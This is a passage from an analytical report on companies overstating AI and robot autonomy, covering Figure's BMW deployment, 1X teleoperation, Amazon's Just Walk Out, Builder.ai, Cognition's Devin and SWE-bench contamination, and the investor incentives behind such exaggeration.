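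The task was to lift sheet-metal parts out of a container and place them on a fixture, where other robots welded them. "End-to-end operations" is a poor description of one loading step. "Fleet" is harder to judge, because BMW would not say whether Figure had several robots there taking turns. If it did, the word was defensible, though few readers would have imagined robots working one at a time, outside production hours. Investors had reason to care about the difference between these descriptions and the actual work, because Figure was reportedly trying to raise $1.5 billion that February at a valuation of nearly $40 billion.

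Adcock replied that the article contained "mischaracterizations and downright lies" and that Figure's lawyers would pursue all available remedies, including defamation claims. The Mimic, which quotes the reply, says no lawsuit has surfaced. An interviewer later asked Adcock on stage whether the BMW arrangement was a pilot or had commercial value. *Figure AI CEO skips live demo, sidesteps BMW deal questions onstage* reports that he talked about what Figure learned from running robots every day but gave no details of the contract.

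Figure's work at BMW did grow. Its *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the company's robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours of running time over an 11-month deployment. BMW confirms the number of cars. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* announces that Figure's next model will sort parts in the plant's logistics area. BMW would be unlikely to invite Figure back if it had seen only a publicity stunt. But the same press release quotes a BMW vice president who calls the first deployment "a pilot", and the February description is still inaccurate despite the later output.

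The robot had to load three parts per cycle, so 90,000 parts make about 30,000 cycles, or roughly one every 150 seconds of running time. Figure's requirement was 84 seconds per cycle. The average includes any time the robot spent waiting for the production line, so it may not have been too slow, but it clearly wasn't working at full speed throughout.

Figure had two other targets for the robot, which were to place parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to need no human interventions during a shift. At the average pace, a ten-hour shift has 240 cycles, so a robot that only just met the first target would misplace parts about twice a shift. If a person had to pause or reset it each time, it would miss the second target. Figure doesn't report results for either target. It does say that "every intervention logged" shaped the next robot's design, so it evidently has a count of interventions,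 which would show how autonomous the deployment was.

### The case for teleoperation

Remote control can be a useful service, and some roboticists think it is the best way to begin. In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, Crowe (2025) notes that no company has shown a humanoid doing the laundry from emptying the pockets to putting the clothes away. Crowe advises 1X to stop presenting NEO as a robot that works alone and to sell it as a way for people to work remotely in homes, hotels and care facilities. Customers would get clean clothes without waiting for the software to improve.

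Whether this would be profitable is less certain. If an operator cost 1X $15 an hour, the $499 monthly fee would cover about 33 hours of work and leave nothing for the robot. 1X would then need to either charge more or quickly automate more of the work.

The sessions also provide training data. While an operator folds a shirt, the robot can record its camera images and the operator's movements, and engineers can train software to produce similar movements from similar images. 1X says that the usual kind of robot software needs tens of thousands of hours of such data. Ten operators working 40 hours a week in a laboratory would need 50 weeks to produce 20,000 hours. A thousand homes that each used an operator for two hours a week would produce the same amount in ten weeks. The data would also come from a thousand different kitchens, which matters because robots have the most difficulty in unfamiliar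 surroundings.

1X's research somewhat weakens this argument. Its January system learned mostly from internet video and 900 hours of video filmed from a person's point of view. It used 70 hours of robot data to adapt the video model to NEO, and 400 hours to train the part that converts video into movement. If that approach succeeds, companies may need fewer recordings from customers' homes, but the system's success rate on tissues was still only 30%.

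Crowe says that if 1X uses remote operation, it must be open about when a person is controlling the robot and build in strong privacy safeguards. Blue ears are a good start, but a visiting neighbour or a child might not know what the colour means. The company should also ask separately for permission to keep the recordings, because an owner may be happy to let an operator see the kitchen for an hour but not want the footage used to train robots for years. Børnich presents this as a trade-off in which NEO works better the more data the owner gives up.

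Videos need a different kind of disclosure because viewers have no app or schedule to consult. "Autonomous" is the most important word in a caption, but it can be accurate even if the robot succeeded only on its twentieth attempt, with a cup it had practised on. A better caption would read "Autonomous, normal speed, no cuts, fourth of nine takes, cup used in training". This fits on one line and includes only information the video's makers already have.

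## Amazon's Just Walk Out and Builder.ai: disputed accusations of fake AI

Viewers of the Miami video inferred a hidden operator from one gesture, and they were probably right. Other accusations of fakery have gone beyond the evidence. In April 2024, many outlets reported that people in India were ringing up the purchases in Amazon's checkout-free shops. A year later, many reported that 700 engineers had impersonated the AI of Builder.ai, a London start-up. Many people did work behind both products, but the stories misdescribed their work.

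Both stories confused three ways of using people. A remote cashier who watches a shopper on video and writes the bill does the software's job, as Nate's contractors allegedly did. Someone who reviews a doubtful bill written by the software is checking its output. A programming firm that tells customers its developers will build their app with AI tools is openly selling a human service. A company could employ a thousand people in any of these roles, so a headcount cannot show whether its AI is fake.

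### From the shelf to the receipt

Amazon launched Just Walk Out in 2018. It used the system in its Amazon Go convenience stores and larger Amazon Fresh grocery stores, and sold it to other retailers. According to Amazon's *What is Just Walk Out technology, and how does it work?*, the software uses a three-dimensional map of the shop, a product catalogue, overhead cameras and weight sensors in some shelves.

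In a typical shop, the customer presents a bank card, phone or staff badge at the entrance. The system links it to a temporary code and follows the shopper around the shop. According to Amazon (2024), the system detects when a hand touches a product on the shelf, and the software then adds the right item to a virtual cart. Weight sensors help identify items such as chewing gum, which the cameras can easily miss. When the customer leaves, the system charges for the items in the cart and issues a receipt.

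The Just Walk Out software identifies some items with higher confidence than others. Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, told Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*, that if confidence falls below a certain threshold, "maybe somebody should verify it".

### What the reviewers in India did

The Information published the original story in May 2023, reporting that in mid-2022 Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India whose jobs included labelling images and video to train the software and double-checking some transactions. Amazon disputed the number of staff but acknowledged both kinds of work. According to Scientific American, an anonymous source who had worked on the technology also said it needed as many as 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* adds that Amazon's target was between 20 and 50 reviews per 1,000 sales.

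Few people noticed until April 2024, when Amazon said it would remove the system from its American grocery stores. Gizmodo then wrote that the cashiers "were simply moved off-site, and they watched you as you shopped" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Amazon’s ‘Just Walk Out’ Technology Is an Illusion*). The textbook publisher McGraw Hill (2024) wrote that more than 1,000 remote cashiers in India had rung up many of the transactions. Both accounts called the workers cashiers, though they had labelled video and double-checked some sales. Theo Wayt, The Information's reporter, called the episode a telling example of how online media distort information.

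Amazon replied that its staff "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". Kumar told Del Rey that the software produces the vast majority of receipts by itself and that people check a small portion before the customer receives them. He would not give the percentage. He said that staff had annotated a significant portion of the early sessions in large stores around 2022, but only to train the software, not while it was producing the receipt. He said the figure of 700 "sounds high" but did not offer another.

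| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 people | The Information | Staff in India in mid-2022 who labelled video, checked sales or did both |
| 700 per 1,000 | Anonymous source | Human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-2022, whether before or after the receipt |
| 20 to 50 per 1,000 | *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* | Amazon's target for those reviews |
| "A small portion" | Kumar | Receipts that a person checked before the customer got them, as of April 2024 |

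These figures can all be true. Suppose that in mid-2022 reviewers checked 40 of every 1,000 receipts before sending them, and labelled another 660 sessions afterwards as training data. Then the source's count of 700 reviews and Kumar's statement that people checked few receipts would both be true, and the automation rate would be 96%. If all 700 reviews came before the receipt, each on a different sale, the rate would be 30%. The count of 700 doesn't show that people reviewed 70% of sales, as some outlets reported, because one difficult sale might need several reviews.

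Amazon's low target for human reviews is the best reason to doubt its explanation. A company collecting training data usually wants plenty of it, but it would want few reviews if each one meant that the software had failed. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* says that staff reviewed cases where the system failed. However, the target may have described how little labelling a mature system should need. Amazon could settle the question by publishing the share of 2022 receipts that were held for human review.

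Amazon's denial that staff watched shoppers live also did not rule out human correction of receipts. The receipt arrives after the shopper has left, so a reviewer can correct it from a recording. The company's blog post described the staff's work as labelling and annotation, and only Kumar's interview, published the same day, explained that they also checked some receipts in advance. GeekWire later understated the human role, the opposite of Gizmodo's mistake. It wrote that Amazon had "debunked" the reports, mentioned only the annotation, and said that the technology "works autonomously", although by Kumar's account it does so for most receipts, not all.

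Amazon had other reasons for withdrawing Just Walk Out from grocery stores, though many readers took the withdrawal as a confession. Kumar said that people on a big weekly shop want to see a running total and whether their coupons have worked, which Just Walk Out could not show them. Amazon replaced it with a cart that has a scanner and a screen. The carts are also cheaper, because a store needs only enough for its shoppers, while Just Walk Out has to cover the whole floor. An Amazon spokesman added that changes to the stores' layout and products would have required significant retraining of the software.

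### Where Just Walk Out stands in 2026

In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close its remaining Go and Fresh shops, including 14 Go stores by Fortune's (2026) count. It said it had not found the right economic model for expanding them. Amazon still owns the grocery chain Whole Foods Market, but its 2024 withdrawal of Just Walk Out included the two Whole Foods shops that used the system.

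The technology is still in use after the closure of the Go and Fresh shops. It runs in more than 360 of other companies' locations, up from about 140 in April 2024, and in break rooms at more than 40 of Amazon's North American warehouses. Most customers are places where people are in a hurry, such as stadiums, airports and hospitals. In September, VendingMarketWatch's *Evergreen Refreshments adds autonomous retail to Washington college campus* (2026) reported a new shop at the Lake Washington Institute of Technology. This growth is good evidence that retailers find the product useful, though they might be just as happy with one that relied on human reviewers.

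The software has changed a great deal since 2022. Amazon's *The Evolution of Just Walk Out technology* describes a model that uses only cameras and matches or beats the older system of cameras and weight sensors. It handles an ordinary purchase in one quick pass. If something blocks the view, or a shopper keeps picking things up and putting them back, the model searches the footage again, zooms in and recounts. Such cases would presumably have gone to human reviewers, so the need for reviewers has probably fallen. Amazon describes the accuracy as "near-human-level" but publishes neither an error rate nor the share of receipts that people check.

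### Engineer.ai and the accusation of 2019

Builder.ai first faced questions about its AI when it was called Engineer.ai. Sachin Dev Duggal co-founded the company in 2016 to sell custom apps to people who could not program. In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Engineer.ai claimed its AI could build most of an app but relied on human engineers in India and elsewhere for most of the work. The newspaper cited documents and interviews with current and former staff. By calling its AI "human-assisted", the company admitted that people took part but implied that they had the smaller role.

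That accusation was specific and came from people in a position to know. But it was about a product that existed before language models could write useful code, so it is weak evidence of what the company was selling five years later.

By 2021 Builder.ai's advertising was more open about its use of human programmers. It introduced an AI character called Natasha, who told customers that "me and my network of geeks" would build their app from reusable blocks. Customers who read this would expect programmers to be involved, but might not know how much of the work the programmers would do.

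### The 700 engineers

Builder.ai entered insolvency in May 2025. Within days, news sites reported that its platform had run on "700 human engineers in India" instead of AI, in the words of a Business Today article quoted by Crooks and Liars (2025). Business Today cited a widely circulated post on X by Bernhard Engelbrecht, the founder of Ebern Finance.

*The Pulse #137* (Orosz, 2025), an issue of a newsletter for software engineers, is the most thorough rebuttal. Gergely Orosz had repeated the story a week earlier and began with a correction. According to Orosz, the Financial Times traced the claim to a post on X, probably the same post, by a self-proclaimed crypto enthusiast with no history of reporting. A finance writer then shared it with more than 500,000 followers on LinkedIn, and many publications quoted that version. Someone who saw the claim in both Mashable and India's Business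 Standard could easily have thought two newsrooms had confirmed it.

Orosz interviewed several former Builder.ai engineers, who said that the AI was real. About 15 people, most of them in Britain, had built a code generator called Natasha CodeGen on top of commercial language models, GPT and Claude. It took a written description of a feature, planned the steps, wrote tests and then the code, and submitted the code for review only if the tests passed. Orosz also published log output from April 2024 that shows the system running. A demonstration video from the same month cuts from the request to the finished code, which made the software look faster than it was. The engineers said that the cut removed a few minutes of computing and that no programmer was typing the answer.

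Orosz also argues that human developers would have been too slow to pass for an AI. A person might need 10 to 30 minutes to answer a coding request, and customers would soon notice. Developers under pressure to answer faster would have used a language model, so the company might as well have connected the customer to the model directly. This argument is convincing for 2024, but it does not apply to 2019, when no such model was available.

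Builder.ai used between 500 and 1,000 developers from outsourcing companies in India, Vietnam, Romania, Ukraine, Poland and elsewhere, and Orosz thinks they are the likely origin of the 700 figure. They were building apps for customers, as the company's advertising said they would, not impersonating an AI. In 2024 the company was working on more than 500 apps, with roughly one or two of these developers for each, which is a lot of human labour for a company that sold itself on AI.

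The rebuttal also has limits, because the log came from Builder.ai and the engineers, who feared that the story would hurt their careers, had a reason to defend their work. Their detailed account is still much better evidence than a single social media post. It shows that the code generator worked, but not how much of each customer's app it wrote. If it wrote only 5%, the viral story would still be false, but claiming that AI built the apps would be a serious exaggeration.

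TechSpot quoted a supposed internal memo from 2022 containing the words "human labor isn't part of the story". If genuine, the memo would be far stronger evidence that the company exaggerated than the number of developers is. But nobody appears to have published it, and TechSpot repeated the claim about hundreds of engineers in the same article, so the memo deserves little weight for now.

The correction spread much less widely than the error. In September 2025, almost three months after Orosz published the correction, the OECD's *Builder.ai Collapses After Falsely Claiming AI Capabilities* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, still stated as fact that the company had "actually used human labor". Researchers who use such a database to count cases of fake AI would include this one.

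### The revenue allegations and the investigations

Builder.ai collapsed over its accounts. According to the Financial Times report that Orosz quotes, the company gave its auditor provisional figures that cut its 2024 revenue from an estimated $220 million to about $55 million, and its 2023 sales from $180 million to about $45 million. Lenders seized most of the company's cash, and it could not continue.

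Duggal had already lost his post as chief executive in February 2025, as investors began to suspect inflated figures, according to Bloomberg's *‘Entrepreneur of the Year’ Brings First Big Bust to the AI Boom* (2025). Heal and Smith (2025) wrote in *Inside the collapse of Microsoft-backed UK tech unicorn Builder.ai* that investors feared the company's reported revenues were largely artificial.

Storyboard18's *Builder.ai accused of faking millions in sales through Dailyhunt-owner VerSe dealings* reports that Builder.ai and VerSe, an Indian media company, allegedly billed each other for nearly equal sums. This can make sales look larger while leaving both companies with about as much money as before. VerSe's co-founder, Umang Bedi, called the allegations "baseless and false" and said VerSe had not paid for services it did not receive. Duggal and Builder.ai also denied any misreporting, according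 to NeuronFeed.

The accusation of false accounting is separate from the question of whether Natasha worked, since a company can report four times its real sales while selling genuine software. The viral story merged the two accusations, so the apparent evidence of false accounts made the story about the engineers seem more credible than it was.

In April 2026 Duggal faced new allegations in India that he had received millions of dollars in laundered funds, according to *Builder.ai's UK founder faces fraud claim in India* (Coyle and Rubenfeld, 2026). The complaint is part of a money-laundering case about Videocon, an Indian conglomerate, and does not concern AI. An Indian court had cancelled an earlier arrest warrant against him in December 2024 because of a problem with jurisdiction.

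The American investigation relates more closely to what Builder.ai told its investors. Combs (2025) reported that federal prosecutors in Manhattan subpoenaed current and former staff days before the company declared insolvency. They later sought its customer lists and accounting policies, which suggests an interest in the sales figures. Laffaz's *India’s ED Files Criminal Complaint Against Builder.ai Founder Sachin Dev Duggal* adds that the FBI stopped at least one former senior employee at an American airport to have them appear before a grand jury. Laffaz reported no charges, and none appear to have become public since.

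## Devin and the testing of AI software engineers

Devin, from the American start-up Cognition, is a coding agent, a program that takes a written request, then writes code, runs it and corrects it over many steps. It appears to have done this by itself in Cognition's demonstrations, and nobody has said that programmers impersonated it, as Builder.ai's accusers said of that company's software. Devin's critics objected to how Cognition chose and described the tasks, above all in a video about a freelance job.

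### The launch and the benchmark score

Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, launched Devin on 12 March 2024 as the "world's first fully autonomous AI software engineer". In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (2024), Wu wrote that it could carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". He added that Cognition had also tried giving it real jobs on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, "and it could do those too!" The Pragmatic Engineer noted in *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs* that the company announced a $21 million funding round at the same time. Most people could only join a waiting list, so they had to judge Devin by the company's videos and a benchmark score.

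Devin scored 13.86% on SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real bug reports and requests from popular open-source projects. Each problem comes with automated tests, at least one of which fails until somebody fixes the code. A system receives the description and the project's code, and succeeds if every test passes after its change. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin attempted a random quarter of the problems (570) and solved 79. Each attempt could last up to 45 minutes, and nobody gave Devin further instructions.

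This is a complete autonomy claim because it covers the task, the operating conditions, the success rate and the human help. Cognition also published Devin's code changes so that others could check them. The best earlier model had solved 4.80% when given a list of the files to edit, and 1.96% when a search tool picked the files. Cognition conceded that neither figure was strictly comparable with Devin's, since Devin could explore the whole project, run its code and try again. The company had also set up each project's software environment in advance, which spared Devin a tedious part of many programming jobs.

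Devin, described as a "fully autonomous" engineer, worked without help on all 570 problems but failed on about six in seven of them, as its reported score showed.

### The Upwork video

In its description of the freelance video, Cognition invited people to "Watch Devin make money taking on messy Upwork tasks!" On 9 April 2024 Carl Brown, a software engineer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, published a frame-by-frame critique. He accused the company of lying, because the video never shows Devin completing a client's job or getting paid for one (Internet of Bugs, 2024).

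The client wanted to run existing computer-vision models on a rented Amazon server. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* reproduces the advertisement, which asked for "detailed instructions" on how to do this and an estimate for the work. Cognition gave Devin only the advertisement's opening sentence, about using the models, and told it to "figure it out". Devin wrote and debugged code, ran a model and compiled a report on the results. The client had not asked for any of this and later published a video titled "Devin didn't solve my computer vision project".

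In Cognition's video, Devin also fixes several errors that it had made itself, although it looks like an experienced programmer repairing someone else's code. Brown found that the file with the errors did not exist in the client's project and that Devin had created it. According to a summary of the critique on Hacker News, the job needed no new code, because the project's own instructions still worked after a one-line change.

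Brown reproduced Devin's result in about 36 minutes. Timestamps in the video suggest that Devin took at least six hours, and perhaps more than a day. The editing made Devin look much faster than it was, which is a stronger objection than the slowness itself, since a cheap program can work overnight.

80 Level also repeats a complaint that Cognition picked a job that suited Devin, though it accepts that companies normally publicise their best examples. The change to the request matters more, because a freelancer has to work out what a client wants, quote a price and deliver something the client will accept. Cognition's staff left out the sentence that said what to deliver, so Devin never attempted the advertised job.

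Futurism quotes Brown calling the software's result "kind of impressive". One Hacker News commenter argued that only the video's description contained lies, not the video itself. That may clear the engineer who narrated the video, but not the company, which made the same claim about Upwork in its launch post.

Other commenters noticed that Cognition had not answered the critique, and the company appears not to have replied publicly since. The episode did not stop its fundraising. Wikipedia's *Cognition AI* cites a report from 30 March that the company was seeking a valuation of $2 billion, and another from 25 April that it had raised $175 million at that valuation.

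### Answer.AI's month with Devin

Answer.AI, a company whose staff regularly try out AI tools for programmers, published much better evidence in January 2025. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) list all 20 tasks they gave Devin over a month, with a verdict and comments on each. The tasks came from their own work, so Cognition had no part in choosing them.

| Kind of task | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
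|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research a question | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modify an existing project | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 14 | 3 |

In the first success, Devin moved data from a note-taking service into a spreadsheet. This took about an hour but only a few minutes of a person's time, mostly spent following Devin's directions to set up access to the accounts. In the second, a team member using only a phone had Devin build a planet tracker. In the third, Devin produced research notes whose code was not fully correct, but the user found them good enough as an outline.

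All five attempts to modify an existing project failed, a serious weakness because programmers spend much of their time on existing code. Three of the five involved nbdev, a programming tool that Answer.AI relies on but many other companies do not use. Leaving those out raises the success rate only from 15% to 18%. The sample is small, and 3 successes in 20 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Still, the result is close to Devin's 13.86% on SWE-bench, so the benchmark was a better guide to the product than the slogan or the video.

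Failures took a lot of time. When Husain and colleagues asked Devin to combine several applications in a way that their hosting service does not support, it spent more than a day trying and invented features that did not exist. One team member spent several hours on Devin's attempts to add a data check, then gave up and wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes. The team found no pattern that predicted which tasks would work, so they could not avoid the wasted time by giving Devin only the easy ones.

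Suppose a programmer could do a task by hand in 90 minutes, needs 10 minutes to check a successful result, and loses three hours on each failure before doing the task by hand. At a 15% success rate, the average task would take nearly four hours with the agent. The agent would have to succeed about 70% of the time to break even. If the programmer instead gave up on each failure after 20 minutes, the break-even rate would fall to 20%.

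This may explain why one developer came to like Devin after a poor start. *Testing Devin* (2024) reports ten requests, of which one succeeded, one produced a draft that the developer had to finish, and eight failed even after rounds of correction. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), by the same developer, calls the $500 monthly fee a good investment and compares Devin to having three to five interns per engineer. An engineer could not manage many more than that, because they still had to finish Devin's work. A product used this way can be worth its price even if its automation rate stays low.

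### How errors compound

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single mistake makes the whole task fail, it will complete a ten-step task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

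By this reckoning, an agent that got 99.9% of its decisions right would still fail most of the time on a task with a thousand decisions, the low end of what Wu advertised. A short demonstration is therefore weak evidence that an agent can complete long jobs.

Real agents do better than the table suggests because they can correct themselves. On one SWE-bench problem, Devin added a line that used a variable the program had not yet defined, ran a test, got an error and fixed the line. If an agent corrects four out of five of its mistakes, 95% reliability per step becomes 99%, and its success rate on a 100-step task rises from 0.6% to 37%. But it can't fix a mistake it doesn't detect. At Answer.AI, Devin produced a colour theme that looked finished until the user tried to change it and found that all the colours came from the default settings.

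The arithmetic also helps explain why agents improved so fast, since a small gain per step makes a large difference to a long task. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some of Devin's improvement came from other companies' models. Anthropic advertises that Devin's merged changes per week rose 3.5-fold after Cognition adopted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6. That figure would also rise if more customers used Devin, so it is a poor measure of reliability.

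### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

As agents improved, the benchmarks that companies used to demonstrate their progress became less useful. For a time, the usual benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a selection of SWE-bench problems that people had checked. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark no longer distinguished usefully between models. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a September 2026 page by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI said this was because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

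Together, these flaws can let a model score well through memory rather than skill. In 2024 Cognition had found one such problem, whose test required an error message with exact wording that the description did not give. A good programmer would fail that test, but a model that had seen the original fix could pass it. Cognition also acknowledged at the time that the training data for Devin's underlying models would include code from the benchmark's projects.

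The tests could also be too lenient. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 that passed every test. Maintainers of such projects would have refused to merge about half of them into the project's code. So a model with a score of 60% might have produced acceptable changes for only about 30% of the problems. METR does not claim that this is a fundamental limit on the agents' abilities, because the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

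### A test of whether the work is good enough

Cognition itself built a test that *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) presents as a measure of whether a maintainer would merge a change. In the version that Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes, an agent works alone on one real problem from an open-source project. Its change must pass tests that the agent has not seen, and graders apply criteria written by the project's maintainers, such as whether the change breaks anything else and follows the project's conventions.

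In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 13.4% on the hardest problems. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reported this under the headline "86.6% of AI PRs Fail the Merge Bar" (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change). That headline is misleading, because the hardest problems are not typical of the changes that programmers ask for. Cognition sells a coding agent and has an interest in how people judge such products, but these low scores do little to promote them.

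### Whether progress vindicates the launch

Cognition can defend its general prediction well. Agents that do a day's work have become ordinary since April 2024, when one commenter on Hacker News wrote that such agents "suck and have sucked since the first faked demo" and many programmers would have agreed. AI Directory reports that Devin writes much of Cognition's own code. The company also published an accurate benchmark score with the test conditions, so a careful reader could discount the slogan from the start.

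Cognition was right about where the technology was going, but that does not justify its claims about what it already had. The claim about Upwork, like the caption on Tesla's 2016 film, described something the product had supposedly already done. Cognition was also inviting companies to hire Devin as a "fully autonomous AI software engineer", and ten months later Devin failed 14 of Answer.AI's 20 tasks.

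Even the prediction has come true only in part, because in June 2026 maintainers would still have rejected most of the best model's changes on FrontierCode's hardest problems. According to AI Directory's summary of a TechCrunch interview, Wu has since said that Devin should help programmers do more work, not replace them. This resembles a more modest line in the launch post, which offered an agent that would complete tasks "for you to review".

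## What the cases share and why overstating autonomy pays

In each of the six cases, at least part of the audience got the wrong idea about how much the machine was doing. The entries for Nate are allegations that no court has yet ruled on.

| Case | What someone overstated | Who got a false impression | Hidden workers | How the truth emerged | Did the technology arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
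| Nate | The share of purchases that software completed | Investors, and customers whose details workers typed in | Contractors, mostly in the Philippines | Insiders talked to a journalist; the authorities followed | Not before Nate closed |
| Tesla's 2016 film | How close Tesla's cars were to driving themselves | Viewers and car buyers | None in the published take; test drivers rescued failed runs | State records, staff and a sworn deposition | Partly: driverless robotaxis in 2026, but not the 2016 cars |
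| Robotaxis | No proven overstatement, but companies withhold how often staff help | Readers who took Cruise's figures to mean that its cars could barely drive | Remote staff, whom the companies acknowledge | Press reports and a senator's inquiry | Yes, with remote staff still on duty |
| Humanoid robots | How much the robots do alone, and how much work they do | Online viewers, perhaps investors | Operators at some Optimus events; 1X discloses NEO's | Journalists' tests, a remark to a guest, BMW's spokesperson | Partly: short tasks, but not most housework |
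| Just Walk Out and Builder.ai | Mostly the human role, in news stories; in 2019, allegedly the AI at Engineer.ai | Readers, perhaps early customers | Reviewers in India; programmers whom Builder.ai advertised | Interviews with an inventor and former engineers | Yes, though Builder.ai itself failed |
| Devin | What it had done on Upwork, and how reliable it was | Viewers and prospective customers | None | A programmer's check of the video and a month of outside trials | Largely: agents now often finish day-long tasks |

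Nate is the only case in which hidden people allegedly did almost all of the work the company sold as software. Tesla and Cognition filmed systems that had acted alone, but misled viewers with a caption or an altered task. In the Amazon and Builder.ai cases, the press made the larger error.

Most of the corrections came from people who knew something the audience did not, and many came late. Overstating autonomy pays mainly because companies tend to raise money before the correction, and sometimes despite it. Nate announced its larger funding round a year before The Information exposed the manual work. More than six years passed between Tesla's film and the publication of its engineer's testimony. Carl Brown published his critique of Cognition's Upwork video within four weeks, but about two weeks later the company had reportedly raised $175 million.

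### Why founders overstate and investors let them

A start-up usually has to raise money before it has built the product that would justify the investment. *Private Company Lies* (Pollman, 2020) explains that venture-backed companies typically go back to investors every 12 to 24 months, and that many are close to insolvency. A home robot that takes six years to develop therefore has to look promising at three or more funding rounds before it works.

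*Ethical Considerations of the Legitimacy Lie* (Rutherford, Buller and Stebbins, 2009) uses the term "legitimacy lies" for intentional misrepresentations some founders use to win acceptance from the people a new company depends on. Unlike an established firm, a start-up has no record to point to. The temptation to lie is older than software. Pollman quotes Thomas Edison's complaint from 1883 that when a man starts working on the storage battery, "it brings out his latent capacity for lying".

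Investors also pay more for software than for labour. Suppose an app charges $1 per order, and an order costs the company 80 cents if a person completes it and 5 cents if software does. On ten million orders a year, the company keeps $2 million with people and $9.5 million with software. An investor who pays ten times what the company keeps would value it at $20 million or $95 million. Passing the workers off as software therefore adds $75 million to the valuation, although customers receive the same parcels. Nisli, writing on a Berkeley law blog in April 2026, calls the AI label "a pricing mechanism". The wages still have to appear in the accounts, so a founder has a reason to record them as research or data collection.

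Founders also have to compete with their rivals' claims. Outlook Business' *What Exactly Is an ‘AI Start-Up’* quotes a venture capital investor who says every company they meet claims to be an AI start-up, sometimes because it uses ChatGPT to summarise its product. If one humanoid maker posts an edited clip of a robot tidying a kitchen, a competitor that publishes a 30% success rate at pulling tissues from a box looks years behind, even if its robot is better.

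Most start-ups can keep the relevant numbers to themselves. Pollman notes that private companies have no mandatory reporting, so they can publicise unaudited figures or none at all. She cites a consultant who estimated that three quarters of the 150 early-stage start-ups he had investigated gave investors misleading or purposely incomplete information. That is one person's estimate, and investors may be more likely to hire him when they already have doubts.

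A stock-market listing would not force a company to disclose how much human work its systems need, because listed companies have to report revenue and profit but not automation rates. Amazon and Waymo's parent, Alphabet, are both listed, and neither has published a figure that would establish how much people help their systems. Tesla's disengagement count for 2016 is public because California required the company to report it.

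Investors often don't insist on seeing such figures, for reasons Aran and Packin (2025) explain in *Due Diligence Dilemma*. About 6% of venture investments typically produce 60% or more of the returns. Missing one of these investments can therefore cost a fund far more than backing a fraud, where it loses only what it put in. Sought-after founders can also turn away investors who seem slow or difficult.

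In a survey of nearly 900 venture capitalists, the average deal involved 118 hours of work and calls to ten references. Aran and Packin think those figures look out of date for the 2020s, when some funds finished their checks in days. They describe "proxy due diligence", in which a fund trusts a company because respected funds have already invested. If five funds all reason this way, the product may have been tested only once, or not at all. Employees and customers then take the funding as a sign that someone has checked the company.

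Once a fund has invested, it benefits if the next investor is impressed. Suppose it pays $4 million for a fifth of a company, and a year later a new investor values the company at $100 million before putting money in. The fund's stake is now worth $20 million on paper, which helps it attract money for its own next fund. Exposing a weakness in the product could wipe out that gain. The incentive is limited because a fund that holds its shares to the end loses everything if the product never works, as Nate's shareholders did. But IESE Business School observes that some investors may encourage founders to fake it till they make it, and that people who went along with a deception usually blame only the founder afterwards.

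Human work also produces training data, so a founder may sincerely see the wages as an investment in automation. Pollman applies a standard account of workplace fraud, which attributes it to pressure, opportunity and rationalisation. The promise of training data is a convenient but weak rationalisation for hiding that work, because a company can collect the same data openly, as 1X does. The data also help only if the software can learn from them. At Nate, people allegedly completed orders for more than a year, and the automation rate was still essentially zero.

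### How common exaggeration is

Six cases can illustrate these incentives but cannot show how often founders give in to them. *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers 614 cases of alleged fraud at venture-backed American start-ups founded since 2000. Among start-ups that had raised at least $10 million, 1.85% were involved in a detected case. The share allegedly committing fraud in a given year rose from 0.11% in 2003 to 0.67% in 2021.

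Start-ups whose founders controlled the board were 88% more likely to commit fraud. Each additional investor raised the likelihood by 8.4%, as one would expect if investors rely on each other to do the checking. Companies that first raised money when investors were paying high prices in their industry were also more likely to face allegations later. The founders' age, gender and education did not predict fraud once the researchers had accounted for who controlled the company and on what terms, which suggests that incentives matter more than who the founders are.

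The accused founders also suffered little in their later careers. They went on to start as many new venture-backed companies as similar founders who had never been accused.

These are allegations, some of which courts dismissed, and most concern money rather than technology. Of the SEC cases, 70% involved false financial information and 24% involved false statements about products. The findings therefore apply more to Builder.ai's accounts than to Tesla's film. They also exclude anything that went undetected. Venture capitalists quoted in Financial Express' *Startup 'AI washing' alarm* (2025) guessed that three in ten start-ups exaggerate their AI, and some estimated that 60% to 70% of pitches went far beyond reality. If even the lower guess is roughly right, very few exaggerations lead to a lawsuit.

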